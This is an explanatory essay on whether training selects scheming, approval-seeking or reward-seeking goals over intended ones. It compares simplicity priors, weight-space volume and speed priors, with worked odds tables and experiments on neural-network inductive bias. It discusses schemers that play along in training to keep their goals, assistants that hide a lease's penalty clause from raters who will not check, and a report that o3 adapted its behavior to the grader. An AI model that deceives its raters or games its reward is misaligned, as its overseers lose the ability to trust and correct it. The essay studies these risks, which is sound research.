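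Once the candidates share a world model, that model's concepts largely serve as the language for describing their goals. A goal adds little complexity if the network already has a compact way to refer to its target. Even if both describe the same world accurately, a network trained on records of reinforcement learning experiments might have a very short reference to reward and a long one to kindness, while a network trained on novels might have the opposite.

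Carlsmith suspects that many discussions assume what he calls simplicity realism, the view that different languages and measures all approximate one objective simplicity. He allows that this may be right, since different measures often agree, but he doesn't rely on it. Parameter simplicity doesn't require choosing a programming language, but the network's architecture and earlier training then determine what takes few parameters to encode. Unlike the choice of language, these are facts about the actual system, which researchers could in principle measure.

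### A million parameters or fifty bits

Carlsmith makes two rough estimates of how much a model could save by having a simpler goal. The first supposes that the goal has to contain its own copy of a concept. Take a model with a trillion parameters, assume that at most 1 percent of them represent concepts as complex as honesty, and assume that the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts:

(0.01 × 10¹²) / 10⁴ = 10⁶

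That allows about a million parameters per concept. If the simplest schemer's goal took one parameter, the schemer would save at most 999,999, or about one millionth of the model's capacity. Carlsmith considers the estimate conservative because a large dictionary lists around 500,000 words. With that many concepts, the figure would fall to 20,000 parameters. These figures are averages, though, and an unusually complex concept could take more.

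A schemer cannot really save the parameters used to represent honesty, because it needs that concept to predict how raters will react to lies. Carlsmith, citing later work by Hubinger and co-authors, notes that the relevant quantity is description length conditional on a good world model. He illustrates this with pleasure and wabi-sabi, the Japanese appreciation of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be much harder to represent than pleasure, but once a model understands both, pursuing one does not obviously take more parameters than pursuing the other.

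Pointers might still differ in length. Carlsmith describes an imaginary database in which pleasure is concept number 15 and wabi-sabi is number 125,355. In binary, the first address takes 4 bits and the second takes 17, so the pointer to wabi-sabi is 13 bits longer. He doesn't put much weight on this picture, since he would need some reason why concepts that are easy to store should also be easy to find. But an argument for expecting schemers doesn't depend on that connection. If the specified goal is at address 12,634 and reward is at 35,364, their pointers take 14 and 16 bits. A pointer to any of the first 100 addresses takes at most 7. If even one of the goals at those addresses would motivate scheming, its pointer is at least 7 bits shorter than the specified goal's and 9 bits shorter than reward's.

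His second estimate limits this advantage. Suppose the world model contains 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a million billion, that could become goals. Fifty bits are enough to give each a different address, so an efficient system of addresses uses at most 50 bits on average. If the simplest goal that isn't a schemer's has an address of about average length, a schemer's goal needs at most about 50 fewer bits. At one parameter per bit, this is one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

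Carlsmith concludes that, other things being equal, schemers can probably have simpler goals, but the differences may be very small. He guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning, which depends partly on speed, substantially outweighs this benefit.

### Turning bits into odds

Fifty bits are a tiny part of a network, but under a strict description-length prior each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves its probability. The table shows the savings from the two estimates and from the imaginary database as odds.

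| Saving in bits | Share of a trillion parameters, at one parameter per bit | Odds in favor of the shorter goal |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 7 in a trillion | 128 to 1 |
| 13 | 13 in a trillion | 8,192 to 1 |
| 50 | 1 in 20 billion | about 10¹⁵ to 1 |
| 999,999 | about 1 in a million | about 10^301,030 to 1 |

So the difference may be important even though the share is small. Hubinger and Carlsmith could agree on every length in the table and still disagree about which goal training will produce, because they convert length into probability differently. Carlsmith understands Hubinger to assume that the probability of SGD selecting a model depends on the model's simplicity in this way, but Carlsmith doesn't make that assumption himself.

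A single number can represent the disagreement. Let Δ be the difference in length between two goals, and suppose that the odds are

P(shorter) / P(longer) = 2^(βΔ)

A strict prior has β = 1. If β were 0.02, a 50-bit advantage would give odds of only 2 to 1, and if β were 0.001, the two goals would be almost equally probable. Nobody has measured β for goals in a large network, and it may differ between kinds of saving.

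Carlsmith's preferred explanation for simplicity bias suggests a weak effect in this range. If simplicity helps only by freeing parameters, then freeing 50 out of a trillion would barely change reward, and random variation in training would probably outweigh the difference. But the exponential rule doesn't depend on freed parameters being useful. In the worked example with a 100-bit network, each bit that a goal fixed halved the number of weight settings that produced it. If training resembles a random draw from the settings that fit the data, and the longer pointer fixes 50 more bits of the weights, then the longer goal is 2⁵⁰ times less probable. In a real network, many settings might implement the same pointer, which would reduce that factor.

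A theorem that Carlsmith calls the Levin bound doesn't settle which goal is more probable. On his summary, if you draw weights at random, the probability of getting a function f is at most 2^(−K(f)+O(1)), where K(f) is the length of its shortest program and O(1) is a constant that doesn't depend on f. This is an upper limit, so a function with a short program can still be improbable. The constant could also exceed 50 bits, in which case the bound is too loose to separate two goals whose lengths differ by 50 bits. Carlsmith also worries that the result may be close to empty. In one explanation he read, the short codes come from the same probability distribution that they are supposed to explain, so "simple" would again mean only "probable". He finds experiments that use an independent measure of complexity more informative.

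The difficulty of overcoming a schemer's advantage also depends on the conversion. Hubinger thinks that if the designers are 10 bits "underwater", a modest measure such as combining several models might be enough, whereas a shortfall of 10,000 bits might require a fundamentally different way of training. He doesn't know the actual number, but he would be surprised if the gap in either direction were only one or two bits. He guesses that checking a model's written reasoning for signs of scheming would gain about two bits. Closing a 50-bit shortfall would take 25 independent measures of that strength.

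Differences in fit can outweigh this prior advantage. Suppose the longer goal predicts a million ratings slightly better, by an average of 0.0001 bits each. The total is 100 bits, more than enough to reverse a 50-bit prior advantage even when β = 1. A prior advantage of this size therefore decides the outcome only when the goals fit the training data almost exactly equally well.

### Reward, approval and intended values as addresses

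Hubinger thinks a model is unlikely to care literally about the reward signal. "Reward" could mean the mathematical value of the reward function or the state of certain transistors, and both are complicated to specify in terms of things the model usually represents. He expects the simplest target to be something already prominent in the world model, which is more likely to be something about people.

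He also expects training to distinguish reward from the intended goal. Designers could change the number in the computer while keeping the human instructions the same, then check which one the model follows. This would rule out a goal that points to that particular number. But if the designers' check determines the final score, a model that pursues whatever score training ultimately uses would also pass, so the test cannot distinguish this more general reward-seeking goal from the intended one.

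A goal could point to reward in general with a short description if the network had one well-developed concept of "the score that training uses". Writing about machine learning could supply that concept. Varied training might also help. If people score the model's work in one task, test scripts in another and a second model in a third, the score is one of the few targets that cover all three. A network that knew little about its own training would need a longer description, because it would have to specify the signal in terms of computers and procedures. Højmark and colleagues found that late versions of o3 changed their behavior according to what they believed the grader rewarded. This finding is compatible with a short description for reward, but it doesn't show that the short description caused the behavior, because the training data may also have favored it.

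Approval is closer than reward to what a model learns from human writing, which is full of people praising, complaining and changing their minds. An approval goal may therefore have a short description when one consistent group of people gives all the ratings. But it is hard to specify whose approval counts, and when. The rater who approves of the cheerful summary of the ninety-page lease after ten minutes might condemn it after paying the penalty on page 70. If the raters change often, a goal based on one person's reaction fits the data badly, and the goal needs a more general description, such as "whoever is judging this answer". Where scripts do most of the grading, the network would have to stretch its concept of a judge to cover software, and reward may have the shorter description.

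Carlsmith points out that the specified goal may be much simpler than human values, whose complexity is the usual argument against the intended-value goal. For a game-playing agent, the specified goal could be "get gold coins on the episode". Even for an assistant, it might be "follow instructions in a helpful, harmless and honest way", which a model can express using concepts it already has. The absolute complexity of those concepts matters only if the goal has to copy them.

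The concept the network has by default matters more. Suppose it learned "helpful" from descriptions of people solving one another's problems. The intended goal can then use the concept unchanged, while the approval-seeking goal needs an additional condition, such as "as far as the rater can tell". Now suppose it learned "helpful" mainly from labels that hurried raters had attached to answers. The concept then includes the raters' mistakes, so approval-seeking is the shorter goal and the intended goal has to specify a correction. If the world model has a separate concept of what the designers meant, the correction can refer to that concept instead of listing the mistakes. The difference in length may be only a few bits, but under a strict prior that would still be enough to make one goal many times as probable as the other.

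Carlsmith considers the possibility that concepts prominent during training are easier to use as goals, either because the network represents them more compactly or because it can more readily adapt them to guide behavior. This would favor the specified goal and reward, which are prominent in every episode. It should also favor approval when people do the rating.

### Predicting the next word

Language models first learn by predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text, a specified goal that may be about as short as a goal can be. Hubinger and co-authors argued in 2023 that its complexity "is competitive with the simplest possible long-term goals", a claim Carlsmith quotes. Almost all the difficulty of prediction lies in understanding the world, which the shared world model already covers.

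In his talk, Hubinger had given the same reason for guessing, without much confidence, that models with this training alone would not be schemers. He expected the advantage to shrink when developers train the model further on human ratings, because a goal such as maximizing human approval is harder to specify. In the comments he gave some rough probabilities and warned against taking them too seriously. If developers kept scaling up reinforcement learning in complex environments indefinitely, he put the chance of eventually getting a schemer at about 90 percent, compared with about 70 percent for language modeling. He put the chance of schemers at about 30 percent if language modeling were the first route to transformative AI, and about 80 percent if reinforcement learning were.

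Carlsmith is unsure why prediction error should be much simpler than reward on the episode. The training process computes both scores, and a model that understood the process well would have concepts of both. "Predict what comes next" might be simpler because it describes something the network already does, and so needs no concept of a score. But that would not show that a pointer to prediction error is shorter than a pointer to reward, because prediction error, unlike the activity of predicting, is a score.

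### The hydrogen test

Carlsmith tests the simplicity argument by examining which goals it predicts. If SGD selects strongly for simple goals, schemers benefit from having more possible goals, and the path of training doesn't affect the result, then the model should end up with the simplest long-term goal, whatever it was trained to do. For example, if "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest goal available to a model with a detailed understanding of physics, an agent trained only to collect gold coins should become a schemer with that goal, even if hydrogen never came up in training.

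Carlsmith doubts this prediction, partly because he doubts that the path training takes is irrelevant. The usual stories about schemers involve goals that resemble the training task, such as acquiring gold things over all time. Human goals also relate to survival and reproduction in understandable ways, although he notes that evolution probably depends heavily on its path and so is a poor test of a theory that ignores paths.

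A defender could say that training makes gold simpler than hydrogen because gold matters to the task. People, for example, probably find "threat" simpler than "hydrogen" because threats mattered to their ancestors. But a bonus for relevance also shortens the pointers to reward and to the specified goal, so the schemer loses some of its advantage. The prior may still favor the schemer if some relevant long-term goal is shorter than either pointer. Reducing β would also remove the hydrogen prediction, but it would remove most of the schemer's simplicity advantage.

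Strong selection for simplicity also makes scheming less useful to the schemer. If a schemer that cares about gold knows that SGD will gradually replace its goal with a simpler one, performing well in training doesn't protect that goal. Carlsmith reports that Hubinger answered this in a discussion by arguing that the model needn't expect its behavior to cause its goal to survive. It could reason that it may already be the model that training's biases favor, and that it should therefore be the kind of model that also scores well. Carlsmith replies that a model that can tell its goal isn't the simplest would have no reason to think training's biases favor it.

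## How many weight settings produce each goal

Converting a goal's length into odds requires a factor, β, that nobody has measured for goals, but counting weight settings gives the odds directly. If a thousand times as many settings produce one goal as another, a random draw of weights is a thousand times as likely to produce the first, regardless of the programming language used to describe the goals. Supporters of this prior argue that training works on weights, not programs, and that a network's architecture makes some functions far more common than others before training starts. They think SGD mostly finds those common functions.

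Researchers write a function's parameter-space volume as P(f).

### A ceiling on volume

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions*, connected P(f) to description length with a practical version of the Levin bound:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f)+b)

No algorithm can compute the exact length of a function's shortest program, so K(f) is an estimate, such as the length of the function's list of outputs after compression. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. With a = 1 and b = 0, a function of complexity 10 has a probability of at most about one in a thousand, and a function of complexity 60 has a probability of at most about one in 10¹⁸.

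The bound holds because functions that random weights often produce can have short descriptions. If one in a thousand random draws of the weights produces f, a code that gives the most common functions the shortest labels can label f in about 10 bits. Anyone who knows the architecture and the initial distribution of weights can reconstruct that code, so f can be specified by its label plus a short description of the architecture and distribution.

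The converse is false, because a function with a short description can have zero volume. The exclusive-or function, which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, takes very little code to write. But a perceptron, a network with a single artificial neuron, cannot compute it with any weights, so its volume in the perceptron's weight space is zero.

The same could happen with goals. In the invented example from the first section, approval-seeking took 25 bits and the intended-value goal 30. With a = 1 and b = 0, the bound limits the probability of approval-seeking to 2⁻²⁵ and that of the intended-value goal to 2⁻³⁰. If the intended-value goal had its maximum probability while approval-seeking was 10 bits below its own maximum, at 2⁻³⁵, the intended-value goal would be 32 times as probable. Valle Pérez and colleagues add that the functions produced by random draws usually lie close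 to the bound. This describes typical draws and doesn't guarantee that a particular function chosen in advance, such as honest reporting, also lies close to it.

Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy*, point out two further limits of the bound. The rigorous proof holds only when complexity is measured by the true shortest-program length, and only when that length is large. The bound also doesn't explain why networks favor some functions over others, since a network that gave every function the same tiny probability would satisfy it too.

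They proved that a perceptron with random weights favors lopsided functions, which give the same answer to most inputs. Such functions tend to be simple. A perceptron with seven yes-or-no inputs has 128 possible input patterns. If the distribution of weights is symmetric around zero, the number of patterns it answers with a 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 127. This is because, for any fixed sizes of the seven weights, the 128 possible sign patterns are equally likely and each gives a different count. Only one function never answers 1, so it gets the whole 1/128 probability for its count. Seven functions answer 1 exactly once, so they average 1/896 each. A great many functions answer 1 about half the time, and those with the same count share 1/128 among them. They also proved that adding layers to very wide networks strengthens this preference for lopsided functions.

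### Drawing ten billion networks

Valle Pérez and colleagues measured P(f) in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one yes-or-no output. A function here is a list of 128 answers, one for each combination of inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. The researchers sampled up to ten billion random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared.

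Some functions appeared many times in the ten billion draws, which would almost certainly not have happened if all functions had been equally likely. The frequencies fit a rule in which the r-th most common function has a probability of about 1/(89r), so the most common function appears about once in 89 draws. If the rule holds down to the rarest function, probabilities vary by a factor of about 10³⁹, but ten billion draws can directly show only the top of that range.

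The researchers estimated K(f) with Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low when a string of answers contains many repeated patterns. Every common function had low complexity. They got a similar result using the size of the smallest logical formula for the function. Neither measure depends on the network, which addresses Carlsmith's worry that "simple" might just mean "probable".

The distribution of weights hardly mattered in that experiment, but in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found a case where it does. Their networks also had seven inputs, but they had ten layers of 40 neurons and used tanh as the activation function (the fixed rule that turns a neuron's total input into its output). Tanh levels off for large inputs. They drew 10⁸ weight settings at each of several weight scales, and the preference for simple functions weakened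 as the scale grew. With the standard activation function, ReLU, the preference barely changed.

The number of functions of complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. At the smallest scale, the probability P(f) that a random network computes a function f fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, so random networks were about equally likely to compute functions of any level of complexity. At the largest scale, eight times the smallest, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but there were so many more complex functions that a random network nearly always computed one of them.

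The difference persisted through training. Mingard and colleagues trained each kind of network on 64 of the 128 input patterns and tested it on the rest. When the correct function was simple, networks that started with large weights made many more mistakes than those that started with small weights. The networks with small initial weights usually learned functions simpler than the correct one, while those with large initial weights usually learned more complex ones. In tests on images of handwritten digits and everyday objects, larger initial weights and more layers also made tanh networks generalize worse.

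The authors also consider a prior proportional to 2^(−αK), where α = 1 offsets the growth in the number of functions as K increases. This α plays the same role as β in the last section. It appears to depend here on the activation function and the scale of the initial weights. If it does, a developer may be able to change it, and there may be no single value for all networks. But K in these experiments measures the regularity of 128 answers, which is very different from the length of a pointer inside a world model.

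### Smooth functions

Other researchers have described the preference for simple functions in terms of frequency. A low-frequency function changes slowly as its input changes, while a high-frequency function goes up and down many times over the same range. Mingard and colleagues cite an argument that ReLU networks learn low frequencies first. Frequency also helps explain the effect of large weights in tanh networks. Large weights push these networks into what physicists call a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so similar inputs can receive very different outputs.

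This preference for smoothness favors whichever goal varies more gradually with the network's internal concepts, because those concepts are what a goal acts on. Smoothness in the raw text of a lease makes little difference. Described in terms of truth, an approval-seeking assistant switches abruptly from reporting problems to hiding them whenever the rater can no longer check, which would favor the intended-value goal. Described in terms of what the rater will believe, the approval-seeker follows one smooth rule and the honest assistant departs from it.

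### Comparing SGD with random draws

P(f) matters for training only if SGD tends to find functions with more volume. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* by comparing the probability that SGD ended at f with the probability that a random weight setting computed f, given that it fit the training data.

Their main experiment used 10,000 images of handwritten digits, which a network had to label as odd or even. They trained a network a million times, each time from a new random starting point, and stopped each run as soon as the network made no mistakes on the training images. They treated two trained networks as the same function if they gave the same labels to 100 new images, so there were 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible functions. They then took a million samples from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that behaves like an infinitely wide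 network with random weights, because they couldn't draw random weights until a million draws fit all 10,000 images.

The two samples had 913 functions in common, which accounted for 97.70 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the random draws. The same few dozen functions made up 90 percent of the probability in both samples. For the common functions, the two probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten, even though the average function that fit the training images had a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. On average, the SGD networks mislabeled 1.88 percent of the new images and the random draws 1.61 percent. The agreement was similar, though sometimes looser, for film reviews, radar readings and images of clothing, and for several variants of SGD.

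A tenfold discrepancy between SGD and random draws is a little over 3 bits. It could reverse the ranking of two goals whose volumes differed by 2 bits, but would hardly matter if they differed by 50. Mingard and colleagues call such discrepancies second-order and find that they depend on training details such as batch size and learning rate.

The experiment also could not measure rare outcomes, because a million runs reveal only functions that turn up often enough to count. About 2.3 percent of the SGD runs ended at functions that never appeared among the random draws. There is also no general reason for SGD's probability of reaching a function f to match f's volume. The first is the share of starting points from which training leads to f, and the second is the share of settings that compute f. A small region can attract training runs from a large area around it. In the 2025 paper, Mingard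 and colleagues still treat volume as the main explanation of why networks generalize at all, but they think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the optimizer adds.

### Training by guessing

Researchers can also train a network without gradients by drawing random weights until it fits the training data, a method called guess-and-check. If the network does well on new data, that must be due to the architecture and the distribution the weights are drawn from, because nothing else affects which of the fitting networks is chosen.

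The method is very slow. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) gives 1/2ⁿ as the baseline probability that a function chosen at random fits n yes-or-no examples. For 30 examples, that is about one in a billion. Networks can do better because they favor regular functions and the labels usually follow some pattern. But when there are few examples, a network that tends to give the same answer to everything can do worse.

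Early results suggested that this is enough. Scherlis and Belrose recount that Chiang and co-authors found that guess-and-check generalized about as well as gradient descent on very simple tasks. Later work gave conflicting answers. In one set of experiments, randomly drawn networks that fit the training data did poorly on new data. Another set, which estimated volume with methods from molecular physics, supported the volume hypothesis. Pakman and colleagues noticed that the two sets used very different amounts of data. They studied the range in between with an algorithm that moves through weight settings and estimates how many give each combination of training and test accuracy, so they didn't have to wait for random draws to fit the training data. Gradient descent's advantage shrank as data increased, which would explain both results.

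In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) analyzed matrix factorization, a simplified model that learns a table of numbers as the product of several smaller tables. They proved that guess-and-check generalizes worse as the model gets wider and better as it gets deeper. As far as they know, the width result is the first proof that guess-and-check can do worse than gradient descent. Large language models are both wide and deep, so these results don't settle how well guess-and-check would generalize for them. Wherever gradient descent does better than guess-and-check, something other than volume is helping to select the function, and it might also help to select the goal.

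### Trading fit against room

The experiments above kept only networks that made no training errors. Real ratings contain mistakes, so two goals will rarely fit them equally well, and comparing the goals requires weighing fit against volume. Singular learning theory, which builds on the work of Sumio Watanabe, gives a formula for this tradeoff.

It starts from a fact about Bayesian sampling. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that the probability of landing in a particular low-loss region is proportional to the evidence for that region, which combines how well its weights predict the data with how much room they take up. The free energy F is the negative logarithm of the evidence. For a large number of examples n, and leaving out smaller terms,

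F ≈ nL + λ ln n

L is the average loss per example at the best weights in the region, and λ is the learning coefficient. If the free energies of two regions differ by d, the region with the lower free energy is more probable, by odds of eᵈ to 1.

The second term measures the loss of room as data accumulate. In the notation of Scherlis and Belrose, V(c) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within c of the best:

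V(c) ~ c^λ

After n examples, weight settings whose loss is worse by c per example have their posterior density reduced by a factor of e^(−nc), so only settings with c below about 1/n still contribute much. Their volume is about n^(−λ), and the negative logarithm of that is λ ln n. If all N of a network's weights matter, λ is N/2. If the weights can move in some directions without changing the loss, λ is smaller and the volume shrinks more slowly as n grows.

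In this invented example, the intended-value goal has λ = 50 and a loss of 0.101 per rating. Fewer weight settings produce the approval-seeking goal, which has λ = 60, but it fits slightly better, with a loss of 0.100 per rating, because it also predicts the raters' mistakes. The table gives the differences in free energy.

| Ratings | Advantage of approval-seeking from fit | Advantage of intended-value goal from room | More probable goal | Approximate odds |
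|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 69.1 | Intended-value | 10³⁰ to 1 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 92.1 | Intended-value | 10³⁶ to 1 |
| 100,000 | 100 | 115.1 | Intended-value | 4 million to 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138.2 | Approval-seeking | 10³⁷⁴ to 1 |

The lead of the goal with the lower λ grows until about 10,000 ratings, then shrinks, and disappears at about 117,000. After that, more ratings of the same kind only make approval-seeking more probable. If approval-seeking had both the better fit and the lower λ, it would be the more probable goal at any number of ratings.

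If the two goals fit the ratings equally well, the odds keep shifting toward the one with more room. A difference of 10 in λ gives odds of 10³⁰ to 1 after 1,000 ratings and 10⁶⁰ to 1 after a million. In the first section, ratings that both goals predicted equally well left the odds unchanged because each goal was a single function. Here, each goal is a cluster of slightly different functions, and each new rating makes the less accurate members less probable. The cluster with less room loses probability faster.

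The smaller terms could matter near the crossover. At 100,000 ratings the lead is only about 15, so an omitted constant of that size would cancel it. The formula also describes Bayesian sampling, and SGD would match that only if the noise in its steps were constant and equally strong in every direction. Scherlis and Belrose note that in practice the noise is stronger in directions where the loss rises steeply.

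The formula also connects the number of weight settings that produce a goal to compression. Specifying weights as precisely as n examples can justify takes about λ log₂ n bits, so a lower learning coefficient λ means a shorter description. In the example, a difference of 10 in λ comes to about 200 bits with a million ratings, four times the 50-bit upper limit in Carlsmith's second estimate of a schemer's advantage.

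### Measuring the room around one network

Scherlis and Belrose estimate the volume of the region of weight settings around a single trained network that produce similar outputs. They start at the network's weights and move in a random direction until the outputs differ from the original's by a set amount, usually 0.01 nats on average (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They repeat this in many directions and calculate the volume from the distances.

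The simple version of this method almost always underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude, because the region extends much farther in some directions than in others and random directions nearly always miss the long ones. The researchers improved the estimates by sampling more often from the flatter directions, which they identified from statistics that common optimizers already record. They still don't know how close the improved estimates are to the true volume.

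Their most relevant experiment compared two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights each. They trained one normally and the other with an added loss term that encouraged wrong answers on a separate set of images, so it learned the training images but generalized badly. Late in training, the second network had the smaller volume, even when they measured volume on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved indistinguishably. But the researchers had deliberately pushed the second network into this smaller region, so the result doesn't show that SGD would have avoided the region if both networks had scored equally well.

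An estimate around one network can also miss most of a function's volume. In the first section's worked example, 4,096 separate ways of predicting a rater's verdict accounted for most of approval-seeking's volume. Measuring around any one of them would give 2⁷⁴ settings, far fewer than reward-seeking's 2⁸⁰. Counting all 4,096 gives 2⁸⁶, which puts approval-seeking ahead.

### Goals at random initialization

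A random network almost never has a goal, since it would first need a world model. Even a network that behaves like the small model Pythia 31M is astronomically unlikely to turn up in a random draw, and a capable assistant would be far less likely. Comparing two goals requires the ratio of two such probabilities. A 50-bit difference would make one goal about 10¹⁵ times as likely as the other, but the errors in the simplest estimates of weight-space volume run to millions of orders of magnitude. Much of the error might cancel if both networks shared a world model, but researchers would have to check this.

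Without measurements, the argument depends on how many ways a network can implement each goal and how precisely its weights must be set to do so. More weight settings might produce approval-seeking because a network can predict a rater's verdict from many cues, such as tone, length or confidence, or from a detailed model of the rater. In ordinary training, many mixtures of these methods would work about equally well, and each adds to the number of weight settings that produce the goal.

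More weight settings might produce the intended-value goal because it depends on fewer things being right. When a rater checks carefully, the intended-value and approval-seeking assistants both have to get the facts of the lease right, but the approval-seeking assistant also has to judge correctly that this rater will check. A small change to its weights could make it misjudge the rater and hide a clause that the rater finds, so fewer such changes would survive training. But if it assumes by default that raters read carefully, the change has little effect on its ratings, and the intended-value goal's advantage mostly disappears. A reward-seeking assistant faces a similar problem with its model of the grader.

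### Goals near pretrained weights

An assistant's training starts from a pretrained network that has already learned to predict text and has a world model, so a goal is probable if many small changes to the pretrained weights would produce it.

To turn this into a prior, someone has to decide how far the weights can move. Suppose further training acts like a random draw from a bell curve centered on the pretrained weights. A goal's probability then depends on the size of the region of weights that produces it and on that region's distance from the center. These correspond to the two quantities in Scherlis and Belrose's formula for description length under a bell-curve prior. If approval-seeking lies 5 standard deviations away and the intended-value goal 6, the difference in distance alone would make approval-seeking e^5.5, or about 245, times as probable. If the intended-value region is also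 1,024 times as large, the intended-value goal is instead about 4 times as probable. Doubling the width of the bell curve halves both distances, and the intended-value goal becomes about 260 times as probable. The width stands in for things like the learning rate and the length of training, so the developer's choices affect these probabilities.

Christiano argues that a model can reuse its machinery for predicting people. This suggests that a network trained to predict text needs little change to become approval-seeking, because it is already nearly a human simulator.

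But pretraining also teaches a network to predict people who know more than a hurried rater. Its training text includes textbooks, published corrections and lawyers' analyses of leases. A small adjustment could make it answer like a careful lawyer, who would report the penalty clause on page 70. On questions experts can answer, imitating them gives the same answers as the intended-value goal. It wouldn't help in the vault, where the network may have information about the diamond that no person watching the video could work out.

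Reward-seeking is probably farther away at first, because most text has little to do with the software that will grade the network. Reinforcement learning could bring it closer, which would fit Højmark and colleagues' finding that o3 grew more sensitive to the grader. But that sensitivity may have grown simply because it scored better, regardless of how many weight settings produce it.

None of the experiments in this section measured the volume of weight space that produces a goal. Scherlis and Belrose used networks that classified images or predicted text, and the other experiments used logical functions and simple classification. Scherlis and Belrose hope that their estimates will eventually help to detect scheming.

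A researcher could measure how many weight settings produce each goal by adapting the 2020 experiment by Mingard and colleagues, which distinguished functions by the labels they gave to 100 new images. To distinguish goals, the researcher would use test cases where they lead to different behavior, such as ninety-page leases with hidden clauses and coding tasks with editable test scripts. The researcher would sample many weight settings around a pretrained network, keep those that fit the ratings, and count how many behaved in each way on the test cases. Fine-tuning the same network many times with SGD and comparing the counts would show whether SGD finds goals, as it did functions, roughly in proportion to how many weight settings produce them. The 2020 experiment used a Gaussian process in place of random draws, but that process describes networks with random initial weights, so the researcher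 would need another way to find settings near pretrained weights that fit the ratings.

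## What each goal costs to compute

Neither description length nor weight-space volume depends on how long a computation runs. A prior that counts only bits gives two 20-bit programs the same probability, even if one finishes in a millisecond and the other runs for a year. In the invented example from the first section, a penalty on running time moved the intended-value goal from last place to first. Several researchers have hoped for the same result in real training, because simulating a person or planning a deception seems to take more computation than reporting what the world model already contains.

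### Steps, gates and depth

That example used a measure that the computer scientist Leonid Levin proposed in the 1970s. The Levin cost of an output x is

Kt(x) = min [ L(p) + log₂ t(p) ]

where the minimum runs over all programs p that produce x, L(p) is the program's length in bits, and t(p) is the number of steps it takes. In 2000 Jürgen Schmidhuber, another computer scientist, built a prior on the same trade-off and called it the speed prior. It rests on a procedure that runs all programs side by side in phases. In phase i, a program of length L gets 2^(i−L) steps, so each additional bit halves its allowance, and a program that needs t steps first finishes in phase L + log₂ t. The prior gives each phase half the weight of the one before.

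Writers on AI safety use the term "speed prior" more loosely. *Musings on the Speed Prior* (Hubinger, 2022) applies it to a family of priors that also includes penalties on circuits. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of logic gates, each of which combines a few signals into one. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the longest chain of gates from input to output. For example, checking whether eight switches are all on takes seven two-input gates. The circuit has depth 7 if the gates work through the switches one after another, and depth 3 if they combine the switches in pairs. Both arrangements have seven gates, so a size penalty scores them equally, but a depth penalty penalizes the paired arrangement less.

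A penalty on circuit size also discourages memorization strongly, while a penalty on depth does little to discourage it. A circuit can look up any of a million unrelated yes-or-no answers by halving the table 20 times, so it can be shallow, but it needs an enormous number of gates to hold the answers. Hubinger therefore regards circuit size as partly a measure of simplicity. He also likes that it needs no tuning. Only finitely many circuits have a given number of gates, so size can serve as a prior by itself. A penalty on running time alone doesn't define a probability distribution, because infinitely many programs finish within any given number of steps, so someone has to add a penalty on program length and decide how much it counts.

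*Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists penalties a developer could add to the training loss: one on the total size of a network that grows during training, one on average computation per task, and one on an estimate of the network's depth as a circuit.

### Looking up an answer or simulating a person

In the vault example, Christiano and colleagues propose penalizing or limiting the computation the reporter uses. To answer even one question, a human simulator has to infer everything a viewer would conclude from the video, whereas a direct translator can look up the relevant fact because the predictor has already computed it.

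A very large predictor could weaken this advantage for the same reason as under the complexity penalty. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to read many of them to answer almost any question, which takes a lot of computation even when the work on each is trivial.

This argument works only if the simulator needs the same amount of computation as the predictor grows, and Christiano and his coauthors doubt that it does. Perfect inference about the real world is out of reach, so the simulator's answers are approximate and improve with more computation. The translator can reuse inference the predictor has already done. A larger predictor does more of this inference, so the translator's advantage might grow with the AI.

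Their counterexample is a training set so easy that modest inference in the human's model answers every question correctly. The simulator then gets a perfect score with a fixed amount of computation, and the size of the predictor matters again. Adding impossible questions, such as reading a well-encrypted message without the key, doesn't help because the translator could fail on them as well as the simulator. The training set would need inference problems that take the simulator a lot of computation but that the predictor has already solved. Switching to translation would also have to save more time than any other change to the simulator. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out a training set like this, and found this counterexample much less discouraging than the earlier ones.

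Hubinger is more skeptical. He points out that a strong enough penalty on time or depth produces a lookup table that memorizes the training answers, so the prior also needs a substantial penalty on length. But that length penalty then counts the translator's dictionary against it. He found many extra terms that help the translator more than the simulator, but none worked without a simplicity term.

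Levin's cost penalizes running time only logarithmically, so greater speed can favor the honest translator when it is about as long as the simulator, but can't make up for thousands of extra bits. In the invented bit counts from the section on honest answers, the simulator took 1,000 bits and the translator 10,000 when the reporter could reuse the predictor's model of people but not its language. The translator would have to run 2^9,000 times as fast as the simulator to make up the difference, which is impossible. When the reporter could also reuse the language, the two were about equally long, so a translator that ran 256 times as fast would be 256 times as probable.

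### The robber who tampers first

A predictor computes the predicted video last. Christiano and colleagues find it suspicious for a reporter to depend on the video, since an honest reporter should read the variables that represent the diamond, which the predictor computes earlier. They suggest letting the reporter choose which of the predictor's variables to read and penalizing it for all the computation needed to produce them. The penalty also includes the reporter's own computation, because otherwise the reporter could read only the raw inputs and redo the predictor's work itself.

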